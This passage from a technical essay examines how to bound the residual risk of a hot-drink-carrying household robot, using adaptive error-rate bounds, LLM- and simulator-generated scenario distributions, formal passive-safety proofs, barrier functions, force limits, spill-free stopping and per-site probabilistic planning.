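The working rate α_t always stays between −γ and 1 + γ, because each update changes it by less than γ and moves it back toward the range from 0 to 1 whenever it is outside. If α_t falls below 0, the region covers everything, so an error is impossible and the next update raises α_t. If α_t rises above 1, the region is empty, so every prediction is an error and the next update lowers α_t.

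Adding up the first T updates gives

α_{T+1} = α_1 + γ · Σ(α − err_t).

The left side is between −γ and 1 + γ, so the sum times γ can be no larger in size than max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ. Dividing by Tγ yields

|average error rate − α| ≤ (max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (Tγ).

The right side goes to zero as T grows, whatever the people, dogs or furniture do. In Gibbs and Candès's tests on share prices, the method stayed close to its target of 90 percent correct predictions through the 2008 financial crisis, unlike a method without the adjustment.

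The bound is less reassuring for a robot carrying hot tea. With a target error rate α of 1 in 1,000 and the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used, the average error rate over T predictions is guaranteed to be within about 201/T of the target. A robot that makes one prediction per delivery needs about 201,000 deliveries, or 138 years at four a day, to bring that margin down to 1 in 1,000. A robot that makes ten predictions a second needs less than six hours, but the target then allows 36 errors an hour.

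The rule's way of restoring the average is also awkward. A single error lowers the working rate α_t from 0.001 to about −0.004. Each correct prediction then adds only 0.000005, so for the next 800 predictions the region covers everything and the robot has no safe way to move. At ten predictions a second, it would stand in the hallway with the mug for 80 seconds.

A smaller step shortens this pause but makes the robot slower to adapt and the bound looser. Whatever the step size, the rule adjusts to a change only in response to errors. Rahaman and colleagues object that such averages over time do not ensure safety at any particular moment. In market forecasting, several good days can offset a bad one, but 999 careful deliveries do not undo a child's permanent scald.

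## Distributions built with simulators and language models

A maker without a sample of real homes can try to generate one. For systems that have no universal distribution, He et al. suggest that a large language model could build P-hat from domain knowledge of the key factors, such as what a robot arm's workspace contains. Language models contain a lot of information about how people live, and a simulator can run a million deliveries without injuring anyone. The method is good at producing scenes that the maker would not have thought of, but much worse at establishing how often they occur.

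### From a list of factors to a failure rate

For the hot-drink robot, the maker would ask a language model to list the factors that affect a delivery, such as dogs, rugs and wet floors, and to weight each factor by the share of deliveries in which it is present. A program would draw combinations of factors according to these weights and turn each combination into a simulated home with a request. The simulated robot would carry out the requests while the maker counted the spills.

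Existing tools can generate both the tasks and the homes. In *GenSim*, Wang, Ling and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write new tasks for a simulated robot arm. The prompt listed the available objects, some example tasks and the names of earlier tasks. GPT-4 described each new task and wrote its code, and a program checked that the code ran and that the task was achievable. GPT-4 then judged three times whether the task was interesting enough to keep. The library grew from ten human-written tasks to more than a hundred. A real arm succeeded in 62.5 percent of trials when its software was first trained on 70 of the generated tasks, compared with 39.2 percent when it was trained only on human-written ones.

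This worked well for training, but the library would make a poor P-hat because the selection favoured novelty. GPT-4's prompt included the rule "Tasks that have more colors and shapes are interesting" and an instruction to avoid overlap with earlier tasks. In a home, the most common requests are probably repeats of recent ones. The library was also unintentionally skewed towards colour-matching tasks, with few rope tasks. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the examples that the model started from.

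For the homes, the maker could use a generator like the one in *HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which was built from real Swiss floor plans. *HomeLoop* started with 3,400 plans and dropped about 600 that the program could not furnish or that failed an automatic check, for example because a doorway was blocked or the kitchen had no fridge. It then repeatedly picked the remaining plan that differed most from those already chosen, while limiting how many came from any one site or group. The resulting 2,100 varied homes are useful for testing whether a robot can cope with unusual layouts. But an odd layout counts as much as a standard one, so the proportions don't match those of Swiss housing, let alone housing elsewhere.

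Some weights can come from published statistics. ElMallah and colleagues cite figures showing that every 100 insured homes produce 1.5 claims a year for water and freezing damage, and that more than one in four people over 65 fall each year. No such figure exists for how often a dog gets in the way of a robot carrying a hot drink. A language model will supply a number, but it learned from text, and people write about dogs knocking over drinks far more often than about drinks delivered safely.

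The simulation also adds errors. In HomeLoop, the robots follow planned paths without simulating low-level control, so the program could not show whether sharp braking spills a drink. Some newer simulators are video models that predict what a camera would see after each movement. *DreamTrue* (2026) compares two such models with a conventional physics simulator across 24 combinations of task, difficulty and robot software. The baseline model often showed failed grasps as successes, and its success rates were wrong by 12.9 percentage points on average. The improved model reduced this error to 7.1 points, but that is still 71 in 1,000, and the robot has to meet a threshold of 1 in 1,000.

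### Coverage and frequency

A generator has good coverage if it can produce every kind of scenario in which the robot might fail. It has the right frequencies if it produces each kind as often as it occurs in real homes. Language models can greatly improve coverage, since a maker can ask for 500 ways a tea delivery might go wrong and get some that no engineer on the team had considered. But a longer list does not make the frequencies more accurate.

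A generator also has to produce rare hazards often enough for them to appear in a feasible number of scenes. If it includes a trailing oxygen tube in one scene in a billion, a million scenes have only a 0.1 percent chance of containing one.

Scene frequencies are hard to estimate because small disagreements multiply. In an example with invented numbers, the robot spills the drink on somebody in half of the scenes that combine a dog in its way, a wet floor and a person looking at a phone, and never in any other scene. Two engineers use the same generated scenes and simulated results but weight the scenes differently.

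| Factor | Weighting A | Weighting B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog in the way | 4% | 20% | 5 |
| Wet floor | 2% | 8% | 4 |
| Person looking at a phone | 5% | 25% | 5 |
| All three, if independent | 0.004% | 0.4% | 100 |

Both engineers assume a fifth of homes have a dog. The first assumes the dog lies in the hallway a fifth of the time, while the second assumes it comes running whenever somebody carries food or drink. The first averages wet floors over the whole day, while the second considers the time just after cooking and washing up, when people often want tea. For phones, the first averages over everyone in the home, while the second looks only at adults who have just ordered a drink.

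Both weightings are defensible. The residual risk is 0.02 in 1,000 under weighting A and 2 in 1,000 under weighting B, so the robot meets a threshold of 1 in 1,000 only under A. More simulations would not settle the disagreement over weighting, because the engineers already agree on how the robot behaves in every scene.

Both engineers also assume that the factors are independent. Even if everyone accepted weighting A, the three factors might never coincide, or they might coincide in up to 2 percent of deliveries, for example if they all tend to occur at dinner time. The residual risk could then be anywhere from 0 to 10 in 1,000. A list of 40 factors has 780 pairs, and a language model would have to estimate how strongly the factors are correlated in each pair and in larger combinations.

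### What a million clean scenes prove

Suppose the simulated robot completes a million generated deliveries without a spill. By the zero-failure rule, its failure rate on generated scenes is below 3 in a million, with 95 percent confidence. This bound is valid for the simulated robot and this version of the generator, but the maker needs two more numbers to extend it to real homes.

Let u be the share of real deliveries that the generator can never produce. Let c be a number such that every other scenario is at most c times as frequent in real homes as in the generator. If the simulator reproduces the robot's behaviour correctly, then

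R ≤ c · R_gen + u,

where R is the residual risk in real homes and R_gen is the failure rate on generated scenes. The first term allows for scenes that the generator makes too rare. The second assumes that the robot fails in every scene that the generator leaves out.

With c = 100 and u = 1 in 10,000, a million clean scenes give a bound of 0.4 in 1,000, which would meet a threshold of 1 in 1,000. With c = 1,000, the bound is 3.1 in 1,000. If the generator uses weighting A and real homes follow weighting B, c is exactly 100.

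The maker could estimate u, the share of real deliveries that the generator could not have produced, by observing real deliveries chosen at random and checking each one against the generator. About 30,000 deliveries without an exception would support a u of at most 1 in 10,000. People could carry the drinks in these deliveries, which is safer than testing the robot, although a dog may react differently to a machine. The check also requires someone to decide when a real scene and a generated one count as the same.

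Limiting c does not require knowing any frequencies. If the generator produces K kinds of scene equally often, no kind can be more than K times as frequent in real homes as in the generator's output, because its real share is at most 1. For the eight combinations of dog, wet floor and phone, c is at most 8, and 24,000 clean scenes give a bound of 1 in 1,000 plus u. But the details within each kind, such as how fast the dog moves, must still be realistic. The robot must also do well in the worst combination, where the robot in this example spills half the time.

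### Hazard scenarios from ARGOS

*ARGOS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to find hazards for home robots and write safety requirements. It starts from a short seed scenario, such as a robot delivering hot soup while a child plays. A program picks out the main elements and looks up their physical properties in a rule base written by experts. For example, a toddler is 70 to 95 centimetres tall, with fingers that fit into a 5-millimetre gap, and a pet can accelerate at more than 3 metres per second squared.

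The language model must then describe an accident caused by up to three of these factors together. For the soup, it found that a child might dash in front of the robot, causing an emergency stop that spills the soup on the child. Next, the model receives the robot's technical limits and relevant parts of ISO 13482, the safety standard for personal care robots, and writes a requirement. The requirement here limited how sharply the robot may brake while carrying something hot.

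Chen and colleagues used ARGOS to expand 48 seeds into 365 hazard scenarios. They compared it with a plain prompt and with a prompt that asked the model to reason step by step about the physics. Another language model scored the scenarios from 1 to 10. For uncovering rare or hidden risks, ARGOS scored 8.2, the plain prompt 6.7 and the step-by-step prompt 6.6. Three human reviewers, who didn't know which method had produced each scenario, scored a sample of 108 and gave the methods 7.3, 6.4 and 5.3 respectively. The reviewers were stricter than the model by about 1.5 points on average, but also ranked ARGOS first. They found the step-by-step prompt's scenarios repetitive. For example, it produced six variations on slipping for one delivery of hot water.

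These results are good evidence that the method suggests better hazards than a simple prompt does. They don't measure how often these hazards occur, because a high score for rare risks means only that the reviewers considered a scenario unusual.

The prompt also limits coverage. It allows only things that the seed mentions or the task requires, and it forbids any other object, event or condition "under any circumstance". A seed about soup and a child should therefore never lead to a scenario with a dog, even though the rule base has an entry for pets. This matters in an open environment, where the dangerous object is often one that nobody mentioned. The restriction usefully stops the model from inventing an earthquake to explain a spill. The other two methods had to follow it too, so it did not give ARGOS an unfair advantage.

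A maker could address this by writing the missing things into the seeds. The paper's appendix lists 22 factors, which can form 1,540 groups of three. A program could turn the groups that make sense into seeds and cover combinations that 48 hand-picked seeds would miss. An oxygen tube would still be missing until somebody added it to the rule base.

### Searching for failures

A generator that produces scenarios at the wrong frequencies can still find real faults. If a simulated robot spills tea whenever a dog approaches from behind, engineers can repeat the scene with a real robot and a padded dummy, then fix the software, without knowing how often dogs do this.

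HomeLoop has 20 tasks, including four that begin with the same smoke alarm, which may come from an overheating pan, a fire, ordinary cooking or a faulty sensor. ElMallah and colleagues tested six models that can interpret images and control the robot. The best fully succeeded on 12 of the 20 tasks in each of two runs. Across all models, forbidden interventions caused more than twice as many failures as missed ones, and several models switched off the stove before looking at the kitchen. HomeLoop thus exposed a weakness that matters however common false alarms are. The best remedy does depend on how common they are, because in the overheating task the pan catches fire 170 seconds after the alarm, and looking first uses up some of that time.

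Searches are more efficient when they concentrate on the boundary between success and failure. *ROBOGATE* (2026) does this in simulation in two stages, and describes plans for 500 experiments with a real arm to check whether the boundaries are in the right place. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) applies a similar idea to real robots, using a statistical model to choose which camera position, table height and object position to test next within a budget of 100 trials.

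When a search targets scenarios where failures are likely, the share of scenarios that fail is not an estimate of the robot's failure rate. Finding no failures is encouraging if the search was thorough, but it does not bound the residual risk.

### Letting real environments correct the generator

A maker can use an unrealistic generator to build the prior for a PAC-Bayes bound, because a poor prior loosens the bound without invalidating it. In *Stronger Generalization Guarantees for Robot Learning by Combining Generative Models*, Agarwal, Veer and colleagues (2021) generated 50 sets of 50 artificial environments and trained one controller on each set. The prior gave all 50 controllers equal weight. They then used a separate sample of "real" environments to compute the final weights and the bound.

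In one test, a simulated drone flew through fields of 23 obstacles and was scored by the share of planned movements it had not completed when it crashed. With a sample of 980 fields, the upper bound on the average share was 20.9 percent, compared with 29.8 percent for an earlier method that used part of the sample to choose its starting weights. With 4,480 fields, the bound fell from 20.9 to 16.8 percent, which guarantees that the drone completes at least 83.2 percent of its planned movements on average.

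The bounds generally improved as the generator added more obstacles. The best controllers were trained on generated fields with 30 obstacles, although the target fields had 23.

In another test, a robot arm learned to grasp mugs by training only on hollow cylinders made by a generator. A sample of 500 digital mugs then gave a guaranteed success rate of 94.6 percent, and a real arm succeeded in 29 of 30 attempts with ten real mugs. These were strong results in 2021, but the guarantee still allows a failure rate of 5.4 percent. The "real" environments used to correct the generator were simulated obstacle fields and digital mugs from an online library. A household robot would need a random sample of homes instead.

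### Many simulated trials and a few real ones

Simulation can also reduce the number of real trials needed, as in the paired-trial method of Badithela and colleagues. With 60 pairs per experiment, the method saved 20 to 25 percent of the real trials when simulated and real scores had correlations of 0.59 and 0.72, but saved none when the correlation was about zero. Extra simulations stopped helping after about 5,000, because the remaining uncertainty came from the gap between simulation and reality.

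The demonstration used about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, rather than a random sample of real environments. That is reasonable for showing how the method works, but the resulting intervals apply to those objects, not to the contents of real kitchens.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, give a simple formula for the possible gain. Their corrected estimate is

real average + β · (simulated average over all scenarios − simulated average over the paired ones).

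If the paired scenarios happen to be easier than usual in the simulator, the second part corrects for that, and β sets the size of the correction. With n paired trials, k additional simulations and a correlation of ρ, the best choice of β multiplies the variance by

1 − ρ² · k/(k + n).

With plenty of simulations, a correlation of 0.7 cuts the number of real trials by about half, and a correlation of 0.9 cuts it by about 80 percent. The tests covered driving and a four-legged robot. Luo and colleagues state that rare extreme outcomes are critical to safety but are not the focus of their method.

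Rare failures are much harder. Suppose 3,000 deliveries, each run both in reality and in simulation, produce no spills, and neither do a million further simulations. The simulator may still miss some kind of real failure completely, for example because its dogs never jump. By the zero-failure rule, the 3,000 pairs only show that such missed failures happen in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 deliveries, and the real deliveries alone would have supported that bound. To get a tighter bound, the maker would need a reason to believe that the simulator misses very few real failures.

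Researchers in other fields face the same difficulty. *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations* (2026) notes that earlier work on such corrections did not consider rare yes-or-no events.

For more common outcomes, simulated and real trials do not have to be paired. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network to predict real results from many kinds of data, including simulations, records of older software and tests in other places, then corrects its predictions with a separate set of real trials. In driving and robot-arm tests, this reduced the variance by up to 38.4 percent. The training data can be biased, but the correction works only if both the real trials and the scenarios over which the network's predictions are averaged come from the distribution where the robot will be used. A maker expanding from Swiss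 flats to American houses could train the network on all its Swiss records, but would still need trials in a random sample of American houses.

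## Proofs that cover every environment within stated assumptions

The methods described so far need either a model of P or a random sample from it. A deterministic proof needs neither, because it covers every environment that meets its assumptions, whether common or rare. He et al. reject such proofs as a general method for robots that work in many places, but researchers have proved that robots avoid some narrow harms, such as driving into somebody, under stated assumptions.

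### A robot that never drives into anyone

*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2017) models a wheeled robot as a point that drives forward along circular arcs on a flat floor. At short intervals, its controller has three options. It can always brake, it can keep the robot still if the robot has already stopped, and it can choose a new arc and speed up only if the robot is far enough from every obstacle.

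The model limits only the obstacles' top speed. They can turn or change speed at any instant, and they may even chase the robot.

No controller can prevent every collision with such an obstacle, because a dog can always run into a parked robot. Mitsch and colleagues therefore prove passive safety, which means that the robot is stationary if a collision occurs. The controller achieves this by speeding up or changing course only when

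distance > s²/(2b) + V·s/b + (A/b + 1) · (A·ε²/2 + ε·(s + V)).

Here s is the robot's current speed, b the braking it can rely on, A its maximum acceleration and V the top speed of any obstacle. The symbol ε is the longest time between two control decisions, including sensor and motor delays. The distance is measured from the robot to the nearest point of the obstacle.

The first term is the robot's braking distance. The second is how far an obstacle can approach during the s/b seconds that braking takes. The last term covers the delay ε, during which the robot may still be accelerating, and the extra braking this requires.

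### How the invariant works

The proof uses an invariant, a property that is true at the start and that no later step can make false. For this robot it is

if s is not 0, then distance > s²/(2b) + V·s/b.

The invariant is that a moving robot always has room to stop before an obstacle can reach it. It is true at the start because the robot is at rest. The proof then has to show that each of the controller's three options keeps it true.

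If the robot brakes for t seconds, it travels s·t − b·t²/2, and the obstacle comes closer by at most V·t. The robot's speed falls to s − b·t, which reduces the right-hand side of the invariant by exactly the sum of those two distances, so the remaining room is still enough. If the robot stays parked, s is 0 and there is nothing to check. If it speeds up, the distance condition already includes room for ε seconds of acceleration and the braking afterwards.

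The right-hand side is positive whenever the robot moves, so a moving robot never touches an obstacle. This holds for any number of control decisions and every path an obstacle might take.

Mitsch and colleagues checked the proof with KeYmaera X, a program for proving properties of machines that combine software with physical motion. They supplied 12 lines of guidance, and the program filled in about 52,000 steps in four and a half minutes. The result holds for all values of the symbols. They also proved versions for any number of obstacles, each with its own top speed, and for obstacles that change direction between the robot's decisions.

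### The clearance an indoor robot needs

Suppose a household robot drives at 0.5 metres per second, accelerates at up to 0.5 m/s², brakes at 1 m/s² and makes a decision at least every 0.1 seconds. People and pets move at up to 2 metres per second. The required clearance is

0.125 + 1.0 + 1.5 · (0.0025 + 0.25) ≈ 1.5 metres.

A person can cover two thirds of this distance while the robot brakes. The robot's braking distance is only 12.5 centimetres. Because the model treats the robot as a point, the maker must add the distance from its centre to its outermost part, including any arm that holds a mug.

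The table shows how the clearance changes with the assumptions. The rows on measurement and braking errors correspond to extended versions of the condition, which Mitsch and colleagues proved. These versions assume only a limit on each error and no probabilities.

| Assumption changed | Required clearance |
|---|---|
| None | 1.5 m |
| Nothing but the robot moves | 0.2 m |
| Obstacles move at up to 4 m/s | 2.8 m |
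| Brakes may work at only half strength, as on a wet floor | 2.8 m |
| The robot may take 0.5 seconds to react | 3.1 m |
| The robot's measured position may be wrong by 0.1 m | 1.6 m |
| The robot's measured speed may be wrong by 0.1 m/s | 1.8 m |

Under the original assumptions, the robot has to slow to about 0.3 metres per second when somebody is one metre away. If somebody is within 30 centimetres, it must not start moving. In a narrow hallway, it would have to stop and let people walk past, even if they are standing still at first, because they might start moving.

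The proof does not prevent mistakes in applying it. When s, A, b and V are all 1 and ε is 0.05 seconds, the condition requires a clearance of 1.70 metres. The paper lists 0.61 metres as the example clearance for moving obstacles, but that is the value for stationary ones. This error does not affect the theorem, but an engineer who copied the number would leave little more than a third of the required clearance.

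### Collisions with a parked robot

A robot that stops at the foot of the stairs is passively safe even if a child running down has no room to stop. Mitsch and colleagues therefore also prove passive friendly safety, in which the robot leaves enough room for the obstacle to stop too. This adds

V²/(2·b_o) + τ·V

to the clearance, where b_o is how hard the obstacle can brake and τ is its reaction time. For a person who brakes at 2 m/s² and reacts within half a second, the extra distance is 2 metres, which brings the total to 3.5 metres. The person must also make an effort to stop, which a toddler chasing a ball may not do.

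A further version, passive orientation safety, is for robots that can see only part of their surroundings. Such a robot must be able to stop within the area it could see when it chose its course. It is not responsible for anything that comes from outside that area and hits it. This division of responsibility is sensible for vehicles in lanes, but nobody can expect a dog behind a household robot to avoid a collision.

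None of these versions fully covers the hot-drink example. If a child runs into the parked robot and the tea spills on her, the robot has been passively safe and f is still 1. A lid on the cup would do more to prevent this than a larger clearance would.

### Control barrier functions and reachability

The invariant describes a safe set, the states that a controller must keep the robot within. Engineers use two more general methods to find or enforce such sets for other machines.

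A control barrier function, h, assigns a number to each state of the robot and its surroundings. The number is zero or more inside the safe set and negative outside it. The controller may only choose actions for which

dh/dt ≥ −α · h,

where α is a positive constant. Far from the edge of the safe set, h may fall quickly. At the edge it may not fall at all, so the robot cannot leave.

For example, take a robot that can change its speed instantly, and let h be its distance from a wall. With α equal to 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 0.5 metres per second when it is 0.5 metres away, but at only 0.1 metres per second when it is 0.1 metres away. A program can apply this rule to the commands of any controller, including a learned one, and change only those that break it.

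The guarantee assumes that the equations of motion are right, that the sensors measure the state correctly and that h reflects the harm in question. It also assumes that a permitted action always exists. If a person walks toward the robot at 2 metres per second and h is the distance between them, h falls at 2 metres per second even when the robot stands still. With α = 1, a stationary robot would break the rule as soon as the person came within 2 metres, so it would have to back away. If there is a wall behind it, it has no permitted action left.

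Reachability analysis calculates the safe set instead of relying on a designer to choose a suitable h. It first marks the failure states, such as contact with a person. It then marks every state from which, whatever the robot does next, the obstacle could move in a way that leads to a marked state. It repeats this step until there are no new states to mark. The unmarked states form the safe set, from which the robot can avoid failure.

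This method assumes a correct model of the robot and known limits on what obstacles and disturbances can do. It also takes a great deal of computation. A grid with four variables and 100 values for each has 100 million states. An arm with seven joints needs at least 14 variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, so its grid has at least 10²⁸ states. Engineers therefore use simplified models or approximations for such arms, and the guarantee then depends on those too.

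Tsai and colleagues point out that most safety filters of this kind need the hazards and constraints to be specified in advance. A robot can also remain within its safe set without completing its task. Kehler's *Statistical Runtime Verification for Geometric Motion Planning* (2025) discusses fast motion planners whose guarantees depend on the shapes of obstacles. When real obstacles do not have the required shapes, the robot may still avoid collisions but get stuck before reaching its goal. Getting stuck is more serious when the robot is carrying something dangerous, such as a pan of hot oil.

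### Limits on force and speed

A maker can limit how much harm contact does instead of preventing it. A light arm that moves slowly and cannot push hard will cause little injury, whoever it touches and for whatever reason, so the maker does not need to know how often contact happens or list the scenarios that lead to it.

A simple model shows how a speed limit works. A moving part of mass m hits a body part that gives way like a spring of stiffness k. At the moment of greatest compression, x, the energy of motion m·v²/2 has become spring energy k·x²/2, so the peak force is

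F = k·x = v · √(m·k).

With an invented mass of 4 kilograms and stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre, the force is 79 newtons at 0.25 metres per second and 316 newtons at 1 metre per second. If the body part could safely take at most 150 newtons, the maker would limit the speed to 0.47 metres per second. The motors need a separate force limit, because an arm can also trap a hand against a wall and keep pushing.

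In this formula, v is the speed at which the two bodies approach each other. If a child runs at 2 metres per second into an arm that is moving toward her at 0.25 metres per second, the force is about 710 newtons, most of it due to her own speed. Running into a table might hurt her as badly. The limit therefore bounds the harm the robot adds but not the total harm.

The risk of injury also depends on what the robot holds. A force of 80 newtons through a padded surface of ten square centimetres may be harmless, but through a fork tip of one square millimetre it produces a thousand times the pressure. A gentle push can make an unsteady older person fall, and a gentle bump is enough to spill tea. Tsai and colleagues note that a person's safety may depend on distance, force, temperature and the carried object all at once. Force and speed limits are thus most useful for machines that carry nothing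 dangerous, such as a robot vacuum.

### A lamp cord looped round a pitcher

For the desk lamp whose cord has caught on a glass pitcher, engineers could correctly prove that neither the robot's arm nor the lamp will touch the pitcher, even though the cord would pull the pitcher to the floor.

The proof does not prevent this because, in its model, an object stays where it is unless the robot or the lamp touches it. This assumption follows from describing the scene as a set of separate objects with positions, even if no engineer wrote it down.

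Tsai and colleagues distinguish two errors. The robot may not notice that the cord connects the lamp to the pitcher, and so enforce the wrong constraint without error. Or it may notice the connection but wrongly predict what will happen when it pulls. To test whether a robot notices, they suggest giving it the same request twice with the same positions, changing only the route of the cord. If the robot cannot see whether the cord passes through the handle, it should look from another angle or ask.

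Some evidence suggests that noticing a hazard is harder than enforcing a boundary around it. Tsai and colleagues cite 30 trials of CORE, a system that infers safety rules for a four-legged robot from camera images. The remaining failures came from misunderstanding the situation or putting a boundary in the wrong place, and none came from failing to enforce a correct boundary.

A designer could restore the guarantee by assuming that any cord the robot cannot fully see is caught on something breakable. The robot would then have to trace every cord before moving a lamp. But a tablecloth with one corner shut in a drawer would need another assumption, and a robot that assumed hidden connections between all objects could hardly tidy a table.

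### Stopping with a container of water

Passive safety relies on the robot being able to stop, but stopping can also cause harm. Tsai and colleagues took their example of the robot arm carrying water from an experiment by Hynninen and Kyrki (2026), in *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots*. The arm held a cylinder 80 millimetres wide, filled with water to a depth of 100 millimetres. Hynninen and Kyrki triggered an emergency stop when the arm was moving at about half a metre per second, close to its top speed in that motion.

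Their controller treats the water as a small pendulum and repeatedly calculates the fastest stop that keeps the surface within 5 degrees of its resting position in the container. The 0.87-second stop used this controller, and the water exceeded the limit by only 0.3 degrees. The 0.73-second stop used a controller that also avoided jerky movements but had no model of the liquid, and the water tilted by 22.3 degrees (16.4 millimetres up the side) and spilled.

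During the 0.14-second difference, a person walking at 2 metres per second covers 28 centimetres. If a robot's distance condition uses the braking strength of an empty arm, the robot would therefore start braking too late when carrying a full cup.

The result also depends on a correct model of the liquid. When Hynninen and Kyrki deliberately made the pendulum 50 percent too long, the water tilted by 8.1 degrees, although their simulation had predicted 5.5. With a pendulum 50 percent too short, the arm took 0.99 seconds to stop and the water tilted by only 1.8 degrees. They warn that the model may not work for containers with complicated shapes, such as coffee mugs, and it assumes that the arm can move freely in any direction while it stops. The 5-degree limit is also "soft", which means the controller can exceed it at a high penalty in its calculation. The method therefore does not prove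 that nothing will spill, although it is a considerable improvement on ordinary braking.

A rough calculation shows how much the cup's fill level matters for the household robot. If the robot holds the cup level and brakes at a constant deceleration a, the liquid's surface tilts by an angle whose tangent is a/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Sudden braking can make the liquid swing about twice as far. To keep the tilt below 5 degrees, the robot can brake no harder than about 0.4 m/s². If it also accelerates no harder than that, the clearance it needs around people grows from 1.5 to 3.3 metres.

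Suppose the cup is 100 millimetres tall, as wide as the cylinder and only three-quarters full, which leaves 25 millimetres below the rim. Braking at 1 m/s² would raise the liquid by about 8 millimetres, so the robot could keep its original clearance of 1.5 metres. Limiting the cup to three-quarters full therefore reduces the required clearance by 1.8 metres, but the robot still has to check that the limit has been followed.

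### The chance that an assumption fails

Critics can object that the missing distribution has only moved. Let q be the probability that a delivery breaks at least one of the assumptions. If the proof rules out failure whenever they all hold, the residual risk is

R = q × (failure rate when an assumption is broken) ≤ q.

The proof contains no information about q, which depends on how people and pets behave in the homes where the robot works. Suppose that in 1 of 200 deliveries a dog near the robot runs faster than 2 metres per second. The bound on the residual risk is then 5 in 1,000, five times the threshold of 1 in 1,000. The actual risk may be lower, because most fast dogs will not run into the robot, but showing this would again require testing a sample of deliveries.

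The maker can reduce q by assuming a higher top speed V. If a dog exceeds 4 metres per second in 1 of every 5,000 deliveries, the bound falls to 0.2 in 1,000, but the required clearance rises to 2.8 metres. In a small flat, the robot would then spend much of its time waiting for people to leave the room. To choose V sensibly, the maker therefore needs some idea of how often people and animals move at each speed, which is part of P.

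Mitsch and colleagues acknowledge this, mentioning that an engineer could take V from the range within two standard deviations of the average measured speed and that the guarantee would then become "a probability of safety". If the speeds followed a bell curve, about 2.3 percent would be above that range.

The objection is correct, but q is easier to estimate than the whole of P. A tester who wants to know how often something near the robot moves faster than 2 metres per second only has to measure speeds, and can ignore the rugs, the furniture and the cause of the movement. The robot can carry an empty cup during these measurements. By the zero-failure rule, if no assumption is broken in 2,995 deliveries chosen independently and at random, the tester can conclude with 95 percent confidence that q is below 1 in 1,000.

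A direct test for spills would take as many deliveries, but the maker may have to repeat it after every software update. The estimate of q remains valid as long as the new software keeps to the same distance condition and doesn't change how people and pets behave around the robot.

The proof also applies to each home separately, so a family whose home meets the assumptions gets the full guarantee, however dangerous the robot may be elsewhere. The maker can use different values in different homes, such as a lower V where there are no pets or children.

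Explicit assumptions also make failures easier to trace. If a moving robot hits somebody, engineers may find in its logs that it braked at 0.6 m/s² instead of the assumed 1 m/s², or that the person was running at 3 m/s, faster than the proof assumed. They then know whether to examine the brakes or the assumed top speed. A robot that measures these quantities can sometimes detect a violated assumption before anyone gets hurt. A proof that permits a certain failure rate doesn't help engineers find the cause of a spill that falls within that rate.

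This reply works less well for assumptions that nobody has written down. In an earlier version of their paper, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) state that collisions can never occur "as long as the robot fits to the model", and that formal verification cannot show whether the model is realistic. The bound R ≤ q holds only if q includes every way a home can differ from the model, and a tester cannot count differences that nobody has thought of. After the pitcher breaks, the logs would show that the robot kept its distance, measured its position correctly and braked as expected. The engineers could then conclude that none of the listed assumptions had failed and that the model lacked something, but they would still have to work out that it was the cord.

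## Checking the assumptions at each site and during operation

A robot that works in one flat for years can learn which doors are usually shut and when the hallway gets crowded. It can also check during each delivery whether the assumptions behind its safety proof still hold. With both kinds of local evidence, a maker could perhaps do without a scenario distribution that fits every home. However, this evidence covers many everyday obstructions but few cases of serious harm.

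### A map with success rates by time of day

In *Probabilistic planning with formal performance guarantees for mobile service robots*, Lacerda, Faruq and colleagues (2019) built a separate model of each building where their robot worked. Each model starts from a map of important places, such as a desk or either side of a doorway, with links between those the robot can travel between directly. Each time the robot tries a link, it records whether it got through and how long it took. A program then estimates the chance of success for each time of day. In one of the paper's examples, the robot gets stuck on a link near a staff kitchen with a probability of 0.1 at nine in the morning and 0.4 at lunchtime.

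These estimates go into a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of moving from one state to another after each possible action. Here a state records where the robot is and which doors it has found open or shut. The program freezes all the probabilities at their values for the time of the task. It then calculates V(s), the best achievable chance of completing the task from state s, by repeating

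V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

until the values stop changing. V is 1 where the task is complete and 0 where the robot is stuck. The result is a policy, which specifies an action for every state, together with its probability of success. If several policies are equally likely to succeed, the program chooses the one that completes most of the task on average, and then the fastest.

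An engineer writes the task in a formal logic that can express the order of events, such as reaching the living room without first entering the bedroom. In a simulated office, a robot had to visit three rooms while avoiding a spot where it might block a fire exit. The direct route had a 20 percent chance of ending at that spot, so the policy sent the robot on a detour. Each of the three doors had a 0.9 probability of being open, so the probability of success was 0.9³, or 0.729.

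This number is exact for the model, but the inputs were assumed. If a real robot had found each door open in 90 of 100 checks, each door could plausibly be open from 84 to 96 percent of the time. The chance of success would be about 60 percent if all three doors were at the low end and 88 percent if they were at the high end. Doors may also be shut at the same times, such as at night. If all three were always open or shut together, the chance of success would be 90 percent.

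The team used this approach in offices and in a care facility for older people, for up to four months at a time. The largest site covered more than 2,000 square metres, with 94 places on the map and four doors that somebody had to hold open for the robot. The model for a delivery there had 10,976 states, and the program built and solved it in under seven seconds, fast enough to plan each delivery afresh. The paper does not compare the computed probabilities with success rates measured at that site.

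### Plenty of data on getting stuck

*The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2016) reports on the first four deployments of the project in which this work took place. In total, the robots operated for 104 days, travelled 116 kilometres and completed 8,444 tasks. The longest run without a fatal fault or unplanned help from an expert lasted 28 days. The table shows how the robots tried to recover from navigation problems in the two 2015 deployments, which lasted a combined 62 days.

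| Problem | Response | Attempts | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bumper pressed | Ask people nearby for a push | 325 | 177 |
| No path found | Wait, back up or ask for help | 1,700 | 707 |
| Stuck on carpet | Send higher speeds to the motors | 263 | 16 |

There were about 37 attempts a day, enough to estimate how often the robot gets stuck and where. Other events happened only once, such as a decorator switching the robot off, which ended one of the seven runs in 2015. A single case is weak evidence of how often decorators will do this.

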